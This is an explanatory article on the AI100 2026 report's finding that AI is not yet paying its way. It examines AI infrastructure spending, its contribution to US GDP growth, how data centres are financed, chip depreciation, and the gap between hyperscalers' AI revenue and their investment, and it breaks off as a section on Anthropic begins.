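# The AI100 2026 report's finding that AI is not yet paying its way

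## What did the AI100 report say about the economics of AI?

*AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, published on 10 November 2026, states that "AI is not yet paying its way." It is the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that asks a group of experts every five years how AI is developing and affecting society. Generative AI means systems that produce text, code, images, audio or video. Scaling means improving these systems by training them with more computing power and data, which is how developers made most of the progress of the past five years. The report discusses the economics only briefly, and much of it concerns science, security, warfare and the public's lack of a say in the technology.

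The AI100 2026 report's finding that AI is not yet paying its way came during an investment boom. Technology companies are building data centres faster than anyone has before, and the people who finance them, some through a pension fund without having thought about it, have a stake in whether the spending earns anything back. But the finding can mean several things, depending on who is supposed to be paid.

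### AI100 and its panel

AI100 began with a panel on the long-term future of AI that the AAAI, the field's main American scientific society, held in 2008 and 2009. AI100 says the panel's questions proved too large for a single study. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed a century-long programme instead, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. Reports followed in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

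A standing committee, chaired by University of Toronto computer scientist Sheila McIlraith, looks after the project between reports. Every five years it recruits a new study panel to write the report. Each panel answers the same questions, so readers can compare the 2026 answers with those from 2021. There are twelve questions, and the 2026 panel added two longer treatments of particular topics, according to *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Stanford HAI's announcement of a talk by the panel's chair. HAI, the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, administers AI100.

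HAI also publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI. People easily confuse it with AI100, which it grew out of, but its editors stress its independence in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The AI100 panel's job is to make a judgement rather than gather statistics, and it judged that AI is "not yet paying its way".

Michael Wooldridge, professor of the foundations of AI at Oxford, chaired the panel of twelve that produced the report. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a story for the technology news site The Next Web, names three other members: Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook; the AI researcher Toby Walsh; and Sara Hooker, who works on machine learning. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (Smith, 2021) lists Walsh as a co-author of the second report too. A German press release,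 *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (idw, 2026), introduces three more members, who work in Germany. Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn and Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt both study how computers process language. Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studies how people and machines behave together.

Nearly all of these seven people are computer scientists. Rahwan comes closest to the social sciences. None of the seven works as an economist, though the other five may include one. AI100's *People* page lists economics among the fields represented on the standing committee, which oversees the project and frames the questions but leaves the answers to the panel.

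This probably shouldn't count heavily against the verdict. Computer scientists can read an economic study, and the panel's job of assessing a field always means relying on other people's work. But it does limit how much readers can rely on the sentence by itself. Stanford HAI's announcement refers to "contested evidence" about AI's effects on work, and where economists disagree, readers have to look at the evidence themselves because a panel's standing in AI research can't settle the matter.

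### Where the sentence stands

Constantin gives the line about AI not yet paying its way in context. The panel writes that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water, and it gives a figure for the chipmaker Nvidia's part in stock-market gains. But the panel finds that AI's economic impact shows up neither in macroeconomic data (economy-wide statistics such as output and employment) nor in companies' returns. The line about paying its way comes directly after this finding.

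Many people who know the report only from its summary won't have seen the finding that AI is not yet paying its way. The panel condensed its findings into twelve takeaways, which are separate from the twelve standing questions. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), an article on the AI news site AIhub, lists them. The fourth takeaway, on economics, describes capital investment in AI infrastructure as unprecedented in scale and speed. It adds that this investment is propping up parts of the US economy, dominating capital markets, feeding fears of a financial bubble (investment or prices far above what later earnings can support), and straining energy and freshwater supplies. It doesn't mention returns, so its readers don't learn that the panel saw no sign of earnings to support the investment.

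The line "AI is not yet paying its way" most likely comes from the full text of the report's fourth takeaway, which would make it one of the panel's main findings rather than a passing remark. The takeaways exist in a longer form than the list on AIhub. Constantin quotes a warning from the last takeaway that the report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it, which is missing from AIhub's version, and the German list from idw has extra sentences in the second and third takeaways. Constantin's passage also covers the same ground as the fourth takeaway, including fresh water, just before the line appears.

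The phrase "companies' returns" is ambiguous. It could refer to the companies that sell AI or to the companies that buy it. Constantin doesn't specify which, and mentions no particular study or data series behind the finding. The difference matters because a bank that buys an AI system can prosper while the firm that built it loses money, or the reverse.

The other is an apparent contradiction. If AI investment props up parts of the US economy, how can AI's impact be missing from macroeconomic data? The answer lies in how statisticians measure gross domestic product, or GDP, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year. One standard way to add it up is by type of spending:

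$$\text{GDP} = \text{consumption} + \text{investment} + \text{government spending} + \text{exports} - \text{imports}$$

A new data centre counts as investment in GDP while it is under construction, whether or not anyone ever does anything useful with its computers. Imported equipment cancels out, because it also counts as an import. The benefit from using AI has to come later and through other channels, such as a firm producing more with the same staff or customers spending money on something that didn't exist before. The fourth takeaway concerns construction, so the missing impact has to be the impact of using AI, or the panel would be contradicting itself within a paragraph.

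In the report's second takeaway, the panel compares AI to the World Wide Web and finds that it is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development. The longer German wording places these fields among the industries that technology has upended over thirty years, including journalism, music and retail. Journalism and music show that a technology can transform an industry and leave less money in it than before. Readers and listeners gained a great deal from the web, much of it free, while newspapers and record companies lost much of their income.

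### From "no visible effect" to "not worth the cost"

The panel's evidence is that it found no visible effect of AI in two places where one might appear. It would take further argument to show that the returns on AI don't justify its cost, which is the stronger claim many people will hear.

It helps to have two terms in place. Capital expenditure is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, as opposed to wages or electricity, which it uses up as it goes. Return on investment compares what an investment earns with what it cost:

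$$\text{return on investment} = \frac{\text{total gain} - \text{cost}}{\text{cost}}$$

If a company spends 100 dollars on a machine that brings in 120 dollars over its life, after running costs, the return is 20 percent. A data centre that opened in 2026 will earn most of its income in later years, so any return quoted for it in 2026 is a forecast. At this stage, the accounts can show only whether income is keeping pace.

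Even a gain of many billions of dollars from AI could be too small to detect in national economic figures. The US economy produces roughly 30 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year. If AI added 60 billion dollars to that, the increase would be 0.2 percent of GDP, and statisticians regularly revise their estimates of economic growth by more than that. Failing to find such a gain in the national figures therefore wouldn't show that it didn't exist.

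The argument from absence gets stronger as the spending continues, as a hypothetical economy shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and its companies spend 2 of them every year on AI equipment that lasts five years. Investors want to recover the cost in five equal yearly parts and earn 10 percent a year on whatever they haven't yet recovered. In the first year, the equipment has to bring in 0.4 units to cover a fifth of its cost and 0.2 units for the investors' return. That total, 0.6 percent of output, is easy to miss. By the fifth year, five generations of equipment are in use, and together they have to bring in 2 units to cover their cost. The investors have yet to recover 6 units (2 for the newest generation, then 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4), so they want another 0.6 as their return. AI now has to bring in 2.6 percent of output, and a gain that large should be detectable.

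The panel's observations of enormous investment and missing returns are connected, because the more companies invest, the larger the gain needed to justify it, and the harder that gain would be to overlook. Whether the gain should be visible by now is an empirical question that depends on how fast the spending grew and how long the chips last. In the first couple of years of a boom, a sound investment and a hopeless one can be hard to tell apart from outside.

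The panel's word "yet" limits the finding to the period up to the time of writing. The panel does not predict that the money spent on AI will never be recovered, and someone who expects AI to be hugely profitable by 2030 could agree with the finding.

### Four meanings of "paying its way"

A person who pays their way covers their own costs. With a technology the costs fall on some people and the gains on others, so one has to decide whose books to look at. There are four sensible choices:

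1. **The sellers recover their investment.** The sellers are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the leading models, and hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run very large data centres. They pass if their income from AI, after running costs, covers their capital expenditure over the life of the equipment and leaves a reasonable profit.
2. **The companies using AI earn more from it than it costs them.** The cost here is the subscription or usage fee plus everything that comes with it, such as training the staff and checking the output for mistakes.
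3. **National productivity rises.** The country as a whole produces more from the work and equipment it has.
4. **Users gain value they do not pay for.** Someone who gets an hour's worth of help from a free chatbot is better off, although no money has changed hands.

Productivity in the third sense comes in two versions. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can go up because people have more equipment to work with, or because they get more out of the equipment they have. Economists separate these with a second measure, total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In terms of growth rates, the usual approximation is:

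$$\text{growth in output per hour} \approx \text{capital's share of income} \times \text{growth in capital per hour} + \text{growth in total factor productivity}$$

If capital receives a third of national income, equipment per hour of work grows by 3 percent and output per hour grows by 1.5 percent, then the extra equipment accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output per hour, and total factor productivity for the remaining half point. If the new equipment is useless and output per hour doesn't grow, total factor productivity falls by 1 percent. Total factor productivity is therefore a more demanding measure of AI than output per hour. Data centres add to a country's capital stock whatever they achieve, but total factor productivity rises only if the country gets more out of that stock than its size would predict.

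Value in the fourth sense is consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States had reached 172 billion dollars a year by early 2026, up from 112 billion a year earlier, and notes that most of the tools are free or nearly free. GDP counts what people pay, so it includes very little of this value, and the sellers' accounts don't include it either.

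The panel's evidence doesn't address the fourth of these meanings. Macroeconomic data bear on the third, and companies' returns bear on the first or the second, depending on which companies the panel had in mind. If most of the benefit of AI so far has gone to people using free tools, the panel's sentence could be true as the panel meant it and still be a poor guide to whether AI has been worth having.

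Suppose a developer builds a data centre for 100 million dollars. The centre lasts five years, so the developer has to recover 20 million dollars a year, and electricity and staff cost another 10 million a year. The developer sells an AI bookkeeping tool to 1,000 accounting firms for 20,000 dollars a year each. That brings in 20 million dollars a year against costs of 30 million, so the developer loses 10 million dollars a year.

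Each accounting firm saves 50,000 dollars a year in wages with a tool that costs 20,000, a return of 150 percent. The developer also offers a free version, which a million people use to do their taxes. If each of them would have paid 30 dollars a year for it, together they gain 30 million dollars of value that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The accounting firms do the same work in fewer hours, so output per hour in accounting rises. But their combined savings of 50 million dollars are less than two ten-thousandths of one percent of a 30-trillion-dollar economy, so a statistician looking at national productivity figures would report no effect.

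The tool therefore pays its way for the accounting firms and the taxpayers but not for its developer, and it raises national productivity by too little to detect. Suppose the developer then doubles the price to 40,000 dollars. It now makes 10 million dollars a year, and each accounting firm still comes out 10,000 dollars ahead. At 60,000 dollars, the firms would lose money and cancel. If a rival offers an equally good tool for 20,000 dollars, the developer has to match that price or lose its customers. If it matches the price, it goes back to losing 10 million dollars a year, although the software is as useful as before.

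## How much is being spent on AI, and how much of US growth comes from it?

Six American companies spent about 422 billion dollars on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment in 2025, 70 percent more than in 2024. Five are hyperscalers, and the sixth, CoreWeave, is a smaller firm that rents out AI chips. The figures below come from the companies' quarterly filings, as collected in the data behind *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note from July 2026.

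| Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 44 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 36 |
| Microsoft | 56 | 83 | 31 |
| Meta | 37 | 70 | 19 |
| Oracle and CoreWeave | 19 | 46 | 26 |
| Total | 248 | 422 | 156 |

The total for the first quarter of 2026 is almost twice the total for the same quarter of 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September, projects that the five hyperscalers will spend more than 800 billion dollars in 2026. To reach that, they would have to average about 215 billion dollars a quarter for the rest of the year, so the projection assumes that spending keeps climbing steeply.

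These totals are a rough guide to AI spending. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in their note that the totals include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Amazon spends heavily on warehouses and delivery, and at the end of 2025 servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment. The totals also miss data centres that hyperscalers lease, and they are leasing more of them. These errors run in opposite directions, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

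Most of the money spent on AI buys computers. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates the cost of a typical AI training campus that draws 200 megawatts of power, about as much as 170,000 American households use. Cooling and other overheads leave about 167 megawatts for the computers. A rack (a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's chips) draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power roughly 1,170 racks. At 4 million dollars each, the racks cost about 4.7 billion dollars, and other computing equipment brings that to 5.6 billion. The building adds 2.2 billion and the power supply 0.4 billion, for a total of 8.2 billion dollars.

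Some of the increase in spending comes from higher prices and buys no additional computing. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that prices have risen for software and for data centre inputs such as memory chips. Together, these increases have been large enough to raise overall US inflation. In the Federal Reserve data, the export price of Korean memory chips rose by 28 percent between January 2025 and May 2026.

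### Is this bigger than the railways?

The AI100 panel concluded that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms. After adjusting for inflation, it puts the current boom at about three times the size of the one in the late 1990s, when companies built data centres and laid fibre-optic cable for the early internet.

That multiple looks about right for 2025. In a March 2026 draft of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh puts telecoms investment between 1996 and 2003 at 0.8 percent of GDP a year. US GDP averaged about 10 trillion dollars in those years, so that is 80 billion dollars a year, or about 140 billion at 2025 prices. The 422 billion dollars in the table is three times as much. If spending reaches 800 billion in 2026, the multiple will be more than five.

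Van Nieuwerburgh's own comparison is much bolder, because it looks ahead to 2032. The steps are simple enough to follow:

1. Five campuses of 200 megawatts make one gigawatt, so a gigawatt costs about 41 billion dollars.
2. US companies complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. At 41 billion dollars each, that costs 7.5 trillion dollars.
3. They complete another 118 gigawatts after 2032 but pay for part of it earlier. The paper's total for 2025 to 2032 is 10.3 trillion dollars, which leaves about 2.8 trillion for these later projects.
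4. Spread over eight years, 10.3 trillion dollars is an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year.

By the same measure, the March draft puts the earlier American booms well below that:

| Boom | Years | Average investment, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6 |
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |

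The figures for the older booms measure actual spending, while the AI figure mostly covers money that companies may spend. The AI figure has also changed between drafts. It was 2.8 percent of GDP in March, based on 200 gigawatts, and 3.6 percent by September. The October version lowers it to 3.2 percent and nearly 9 trillion dollars, according to Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*.

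Greenstein objects that the paper only describes a scenario in which a particular list of projects goes ahead. A forecast would also have to allow for shortages, rising prices, local politics and companies changing their minds. The electricity needed is alone some reason to share the doubt. At full capacity, 183 gigawatts of campuses would use more power than all the homes in the United States. Greenstein thinks it plausible that companies will build only half of what the 3.2 percent figure implies. Spending would then be 1.6 percent of GDP, the same share as for the interstate highways and much less than for the railways.

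Soto and colleagues describe one way to estimate the size of the AI boom in the United States so far, which is to extend the spending trend from before 2023 and count anything above it as the AI build-out. The crudest version assumes spending would have stayed at its 2022 level. Investment in computers and related equipment rose from an average of 160 billion dollars in 2022 to an annual rate of 384 billion by the first quarter of 2026, and data centre construction rose from 13 billion to 58 billion. Together these increases come to about 270 billion dollars a year, a little under 1 percent of GDP.

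That figure is much lower than the hyperscalers' totals suggest, partly because those totals include warehouses, land and data centres abroad. It is also too low, since it leaves out power lines, networking equipment and software. But it puts the AI boom of early 2026 roughly level with the telecoms boom as a share of the economy, and far below the railway boom. The panel's claim holds in inflation-adjusted dollars. As a share of GDP, AI spending has yet to exceed the largest of the earlier booms, and will do so only if companies carry out much of their planned spending.

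### From cash to debt

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with money from their other businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that their capital expenditure was about 97 billion dollars in 2020, and that the projection for 2026 exceeds, for the first time, their combined operating cash flow, which is the cash their ordinary business generates in a year before any investment.

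*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, puts the crossover earlier, in the third quarter of 2025. That was when the largest technology firms first spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. The dates probably differ because the post measures earnings as profit and the other source measures them as cash flow. Profit is what remains of earnings after deducting depreciation of equipment, so rising investment overtakes it before it overtakes cash flow.

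A company that doesn't want to pay for a whole data centre up front can sign a long lease with a developer, who borrows the money to build it. Lenders accept this because tenants such as Microsoft and Amazon are very likely to pay the rent. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the March draft, so they rented computing power from hyperscalers and relied on the hyperscalers' credit.

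Another method is to put the data centre into a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which owns only that asset and borrows against it. Meta did something similar with Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt project costing around 30 billion dollars. Meta first owned all of it, then sold 80 percent of the equity to outside investors. At 41 billion dollars a gigawatt, a campus of that size would cost 82 billion dollars with its computers. The buildings and power supply alone would cost about 26 billion, so Hyperion's price seems to leave out most of the chips.

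That fits a pattern in the March draft. Hyperscalers tend to buy the computers with their own money and let outsiders finance the buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' computing needs will require 2.9 trillion dollars of investment between 2025 and 2028, about 40 percent of it debt. But most of the debt is for buildings and power equipment, where loans often cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost. A hyperscaler's accounts can therefore show little debt even when the company that owns its data centre has borrowed heavily.

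Morgan Stanley expected most of the borrowing, about $800 billion, to come from private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks or the bond market). It expected only about $200 billion of corporate debt over the four years. The AI100 panel counts more than $500 billion of AI-related corporate bonds by mid-2026. The two figures may not cover the same borrowers, because "AI-related" can include chipmakers and power companies. Even so, companies appear to have borrowed much more through bonds, and much sooner, than the bank expected.

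*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. It added that the boom could last only if AI firms met high expectations for their earnings. Debt makes meeting those expectations more urgent, because shareholders can wait years for a data centre to make money, but lenders are due interest on fixed dates even if nobody is renting the computers.

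### Nearly all of US growth, or none of it

The panel cites "some estimates" that AI investment made up half of US economic growth in 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment over the whole year at "basically zero". Both economists know the national accounts well, so the difference between their figures must come from what they chose to count.

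Imports explain much of it. Suppose a company spends 100 dollars on a data centre in the United States. With costs divided as on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, 68 dollars go on computing equipment and 32 on the building and its power supply. Suppose also that 60 of the 68 dollars buy chips and servers from abroad. Investment goes up by 100 dollars and imports go up by 60, which statisticians subtract:

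$$100 \text{ (investment)} - 60 \text{ (imports)} = 40 \text{ (added to GDP)}$$

An economist who counts only investment will credit AI with 100 dollars, but subtracting imports reduces that to 40 dollars.

Growth also depends on whether companies are spending more than they did the year before. Suppose that 60 percent of the spending always goes on imports, and that spending rises, levels off and then falls:

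| Year | Spending on data centres | Part produced at home | Effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | |
| 2 | 150 | 60 | +20 |
| 3 | 150 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | 48 | −12 |

In the third year, companies spend as much as they ever have but add nothing to growth. In the fourth, they still spend more than in the first but reduce growth. If the hyperscalers spend $800 billion in both 2026 and 2027, their contribution to growth in 2027 will be about zero.

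For a small part of the economy, the arithmetic comes down to a simple rule:

$$\text{contribution to growth} \approx \text{share of GDP} \times \text{growth rate of the spending}$$

In the first quarter of 2025, the biggest surge in computer investment for years added nothing to GDP once trade is counted. At the end of 2024, American companies were buying computers and related equipment at a rate of $186 billion a year, about 0.62 percent of GDP. That spending jumped 20 percent in one quarter, or about 80 percent at an annual rate if one simply multiplies by four. Multiplying 0.62 percent by 80 percent gives a contribution of about 0.5 percentage points to annualized growth, and the Federal Reserve data show 0.49. But imports of computers and parts also jumped, and net trade in them subtracted 0.49 points.

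Imports didn't offset the equipment so neatly all year. In the second and third quarters, computers added 0.38 and 0.34 points and net trade subtracted almost nothing, perhaps because companies had stocked up before new tariffs took effect. Averaging the four quarters of 2025 evens out most of that. It also shows how far the answer depends on the choice of categories:

| What one counts | Average contribution in 2025, percentage points | Share of growth, if GDP grew by 2 percent |
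|---|---|---|
| Software, data centres, power facilities and computers, ignoring trade | 0.80 | 40 percent |
| The same, after net trade in computers and parts | 0.52 | 26 percent |
| The same again, without software | 0.21 | 10 percent |

The US economy grew by roughly 2 percent in 2025, so AI accounted for between a tenth and two-fifths of that growth, depending on which of these three defensible counting methods is used.

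Software is the hardest category to judge because it includes payroll systems and video games as well as AI. Its contribution averaged 0.32 points in 2022, fell to about 0.1 points in 2024, and recovered to 0.31 points in 2025. AI may account for some of that recovery, but software contributed no more in 2025 than in 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT was released. AI's true contribution probably lies between the figures in the last two rows of the table.

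Soto and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these data. The national accounts have no line for AI. "Power facilities" covers electrical work for factories and homes as well as data centres. Networking equipment is missing because its category also includes mobile phones. Some imported computers are household laptops, which are not investment, so Soto and colleagues count only part of the trade in computers, based on how much of the country's wider trade consists of capital goods rather than consumer goods.

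Furman got 92 percent by dividing the whole increase in investment, including imported equipment, by GDP growth, which is measured after subtracting imports. The figure also covers a half-year when companies were rushing to import goods ahead of tariffs, which held down measured growth and so raised investment's share of it. If GDP had grown by only 0.1 percent, a contribution of half a percentage point would have been 500 percent of growth. Furman's arithmetic is correct for the categories it covers, but those categories are much broader than AI, and many people took the figure to mean that AI was producing nearly all of the country's growth. Furman also warned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster.

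Hatzius subtracts imports, and argues that much of America's spending on AI adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea, where the chips are made. The bottom row of the table comes close to this view. Without software, the contribution was 0.08 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.02 in the fourth, which is basically zero. It was higher in the middle two quarters, at 0.42 and 0.33 points, so "small" describes the year better than "zero".

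The panel repeats an estimate that AI accounts for half of US growth, which looks too high. Even the highest estimate in the table is only 40 percent. An economist could reach half by counting more categories. For example, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, reports that researchers at the St. Louis Fed also count research and development. But adding categories brings in more spending that isn't on AI, and unless imports are subtracted, the result measures what Americans bought instead of what they produced. A figure between a tenth and a quarter is easier to defend.

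Van Nieuwerburgh takes the opposite view. The March draft attributes essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, and Van Nieuwerburgh goes further in a Columbia Business School article: "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." Federal Reserve data show why views of the quarter differ so much. Investment in the four categories added 0.75 percentage points to growth, a lot in a weak quarter, but net trade in computers subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14.

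The remark about a recession also assumes that nothing would have replaced the data centres. Without them, some of the electricians would have worked on other projects and some of the money would have gone to other borrowers. But the boom may also have supported growth in ways that none of these calculations include. Constantin reports that the panel attributes more than 15 percent of US stock-market gains in 2025 to Nvidia alone, and people whose shares go up tend to spend more. Accounting can divide up the growth that happened, but estimating how much there would have been without AI requires a model of the whole economy, and economists' models give different answers.

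None of this growth is a return on the investment. When the 100-dollar data centre adds 40 dollars to US output, its owner has only spent money. The owner still has to earn back the full 100 from customers, including the 60 that went abroad, plus interest on any borrowing and a profit. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports an estimate that hyperscalers' spending since 2024 already exceeds their AI revenue by nearly 1 trillion dollars.

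## Do the companies selling AI earn enough to cover the cost?

*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, by two economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), estimates a gap of nearly $1 trillion between spending and revenue. The gap alone doesn't show that the investment is failing, because every large investment begins with one. A company has paid for nearly all of a data centre by the day it opens, before the centre has earned anything. The race in the title is to earn enough to cover the spending before the chips get too old.

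A standard formula gives the revenue a company needs each year to win that race:

$$\text{revenue needed each year} = \frac{C}{m} \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Here *C* is the investment and *n* is the number of years the equipment earns money. The cost of capital, *r*, is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and *m* is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. Banks use the second fraction to set mortgage payments. Multiplying a loan by this fraction gives the fixed yearly payment that repays it with interest in *n* years.

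If a company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, and its cost of capital is 10 percent, the yearly payment is $26.4 billion. If running costs are half of revenue, the company needs twice that much in revenue, or about $53 billion a year, to cover its costs. If the chips last only three years, the payment rises to $40.2 billion and the revenue needed to about $80 billion.

| Life of the chips | Revenue needed if 50 percent is left after running costs | If 60 percent is left |
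|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $80 billion | $67 billion |
| 4 years | $63 billion | $53 billion |
| 5 years | $53 billion | $44 billion |
| 6 years | $46 billion | $38 billion |

A data centre is a bit easier to pay off than chips alone, because the building lasts longer. Computing equipment accounts for about 68 percent of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus. Assuming the other 32 percent buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty years, the revenue needed at a 50 percent margin falls to $43 billion if chips last five years and $62 billion if they last three.

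The venture capitalist Tunguz does a rougher version of this sum for $431 billion of investment. Dividing by five years gives $86 billion, and 5 percent interest on the whole amount adds $22 billion. At a 60 percent margin, the owners need $180 billion of revenue a year. This method charges interest on the full debt every year, even though the owners are paying it down. The formula accounts for those repayments and gives $166 billion at the same rate. But 5 percent is what a safe borrower pays a lender, and shareholders want more. At 10 percent the formula gives $190 billion, so Tunguz's $180 billion is about right.

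### How long do chips keep their value?

Technology firms generally expect AI chips to earn money for five or six years, according to Bernstein and Cummings, and then value them at zero. Over those years they record depreciation, a yearly charge for the ageing of the equipment. The charge uses no cash because the firms have already paid for the chips. Managers have some freedom to choose how many years to spread it over.

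That choice can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a company has $60 billion of chips that bring in $15 billion a year after running costs. If it spreads the cost of the chips over six years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and it reports an annual profit of $5 billion. If it spreads the cost over three years, depreciation is $20 billion a year and it reports an annual loss of $5 billion, even though the same money came in. If the company chooses six years and the chips turn out to be worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $30 billion, which more than cancels the $15 billion of profit it has reported. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* makes this point about long accounting lifetimes but adds that the size of any shortfall is disputed.

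People who expect chips to have short lives usually think they will become unprofitable to run before they break. A five-year-old chip may still work but not be worth its electricity. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, and a campus has limited power, so an old rack takes up capacity that a new one could use more profitably. Dubach adds that falling AI prices may attract customers but also shorten the time in which expensive hardware can earn a decent return. Van Nieuwerburgh lists obsolescence and uncertain resale values among the risks to investors.

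In 2026, though, computing power was scarce enough to favour owners of older chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic says computing power rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. In such a market, owners of three-year-old chips can probably rent them out fairly easily. But the 2026 shortage is weak evidence about 2030, when companies will have finished many of the data centres they are now building. Assuming a chip life of five or six years looks reasonable while the shortage lasts, but is riskier for chips bought at the end of it.

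### The trillion-dollar gap

Bernstein and Cummings estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have together spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and taken in $277 billion of AI revenue. Their model takes the spending as given and calculates the revenue needed to justify it. A dollar earned later counts for less than a dollar earned now, because investors could have earned a return on the money in the meantime.

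They apply two standards. The easier is breaking even, which means covering the investment and each firm's cost of capital. The harder is earning as much on AI as the firms earn on their existing businesses.

| Revenue required | To break even | To match existing businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Over six years, for spending since 2024 | $2.4 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| In the next year alone | $520 billion | $850 billion |
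| Over ten years, with planned spending to 2030 | $13.1 trillion | $18.7 trillion |

With a six-year life, an 8 percent cost of capital and half of revenue left after running costs, the formula gives a break-even figure for next year of $519 billion in annual revenue on $1.2 trillion of investment. With the same asset life and margin, annual revenue of $850 billion would give a return of about 27 percent. Most companies would be very happy with half that return, so investors could still do well if revenue fell far short of $850 billion.

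Bernstein and Cummings say the six companies will need three to four and a half times this year's AI revenue next year, which implies that they are earning roughly $180 billion from AI in 2026. They also say revenue would have to grow 13 to 45 times in six years, depending on how the revenue arrives. That is more growth than their own totals seem to require. Starting from $180 billion this year, growth of about 23 percent a year would reach the break-even total over the next six years, and about 38 percent a year would reach the higher total. Annual revenue would then be 3.5 to 7 times what it is today.

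But smooth revenue growth is an odd assumption for chips that companies have already installed. Those chips can't serve more customers every year, and most of them will be scrap by the early 2030s. Companies therefore have to earn revenue from them early, which is why the amount required next year is so large.

According to Peck's summary of the analysis, the companies would need to triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. This must be a misunderstanding, since revenue that started at $180 billion and tripled every year would exceed world economic output within six years. Bernstein and Cummings call for an increase that large only in the first year.

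Peck also points out that the analysis assumes no meaningful rise in the cost of capital, although interest rates are going up. Raising the cost of capital from 8 to 10 percent in the formula adds about $32 billion to the $519 billion, much less than the increase of about $205 billion from cutting the life of the equipment from six years to four.

The $277 billion is probably the least reliable number. All six companies have large businesses besides AI, so someone has to decide which sales to credit to it. For example, Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, and if that sells more advertising, Meta's invoices won't show that the extra revenue came from AI. An estimate that leaves out such gains makes the gap look too large. But the companies also have to pay running costs out of their revenue. If those costs took half of the $277 billion, only about $139 billion would be left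 to set against the $1.2 trillion.

Other analysts have independently reached similar totals. Bernstein and Cummings's *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) cites a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, in which estimates of the additional AI revenue needed by 2030 cluster between $2.4 trillion and $3 trillion a year. The paper describes this as five or six times current revenue. That implies $400 billion to $600 billion today, far more than the $180 billion the six companies are earning, so the comparison presumably counts a wider group of sellers. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates all start from much the same spending plans. If companies cut those plans, the revenue they need falls too.

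Goldman Sachs published an analysis in the same month. Peck reports that the bank also found hyperscalers' AI revenue to be below what they need to break even on their capital expenditure, but was more optimistic about an eventual return. Cummings also told Peck that AI companies could eventually compete for trillions of dollars of profit, but doesn't expect the money to come soon enough.

Companies might not recover today's investment in AI even if profits eventually boom, because about two-thirds of the money has gone on equipment that doesn't last. A hyperscaler that makes a fortune from AI in 2033 will be earning it on chips it bought around 2030, and will still have lost money on those it bought in 2025. Building a railway ten years early, by contrast, might not matter much, because the track would still be there. Some of what the early AI spending bought will carry over too, including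 the buildings, the power connections and the customers.

### Anthropic's brief profit

AI developers are easier to judge than hyperscalers because AI is their whole business. Anthropic also had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

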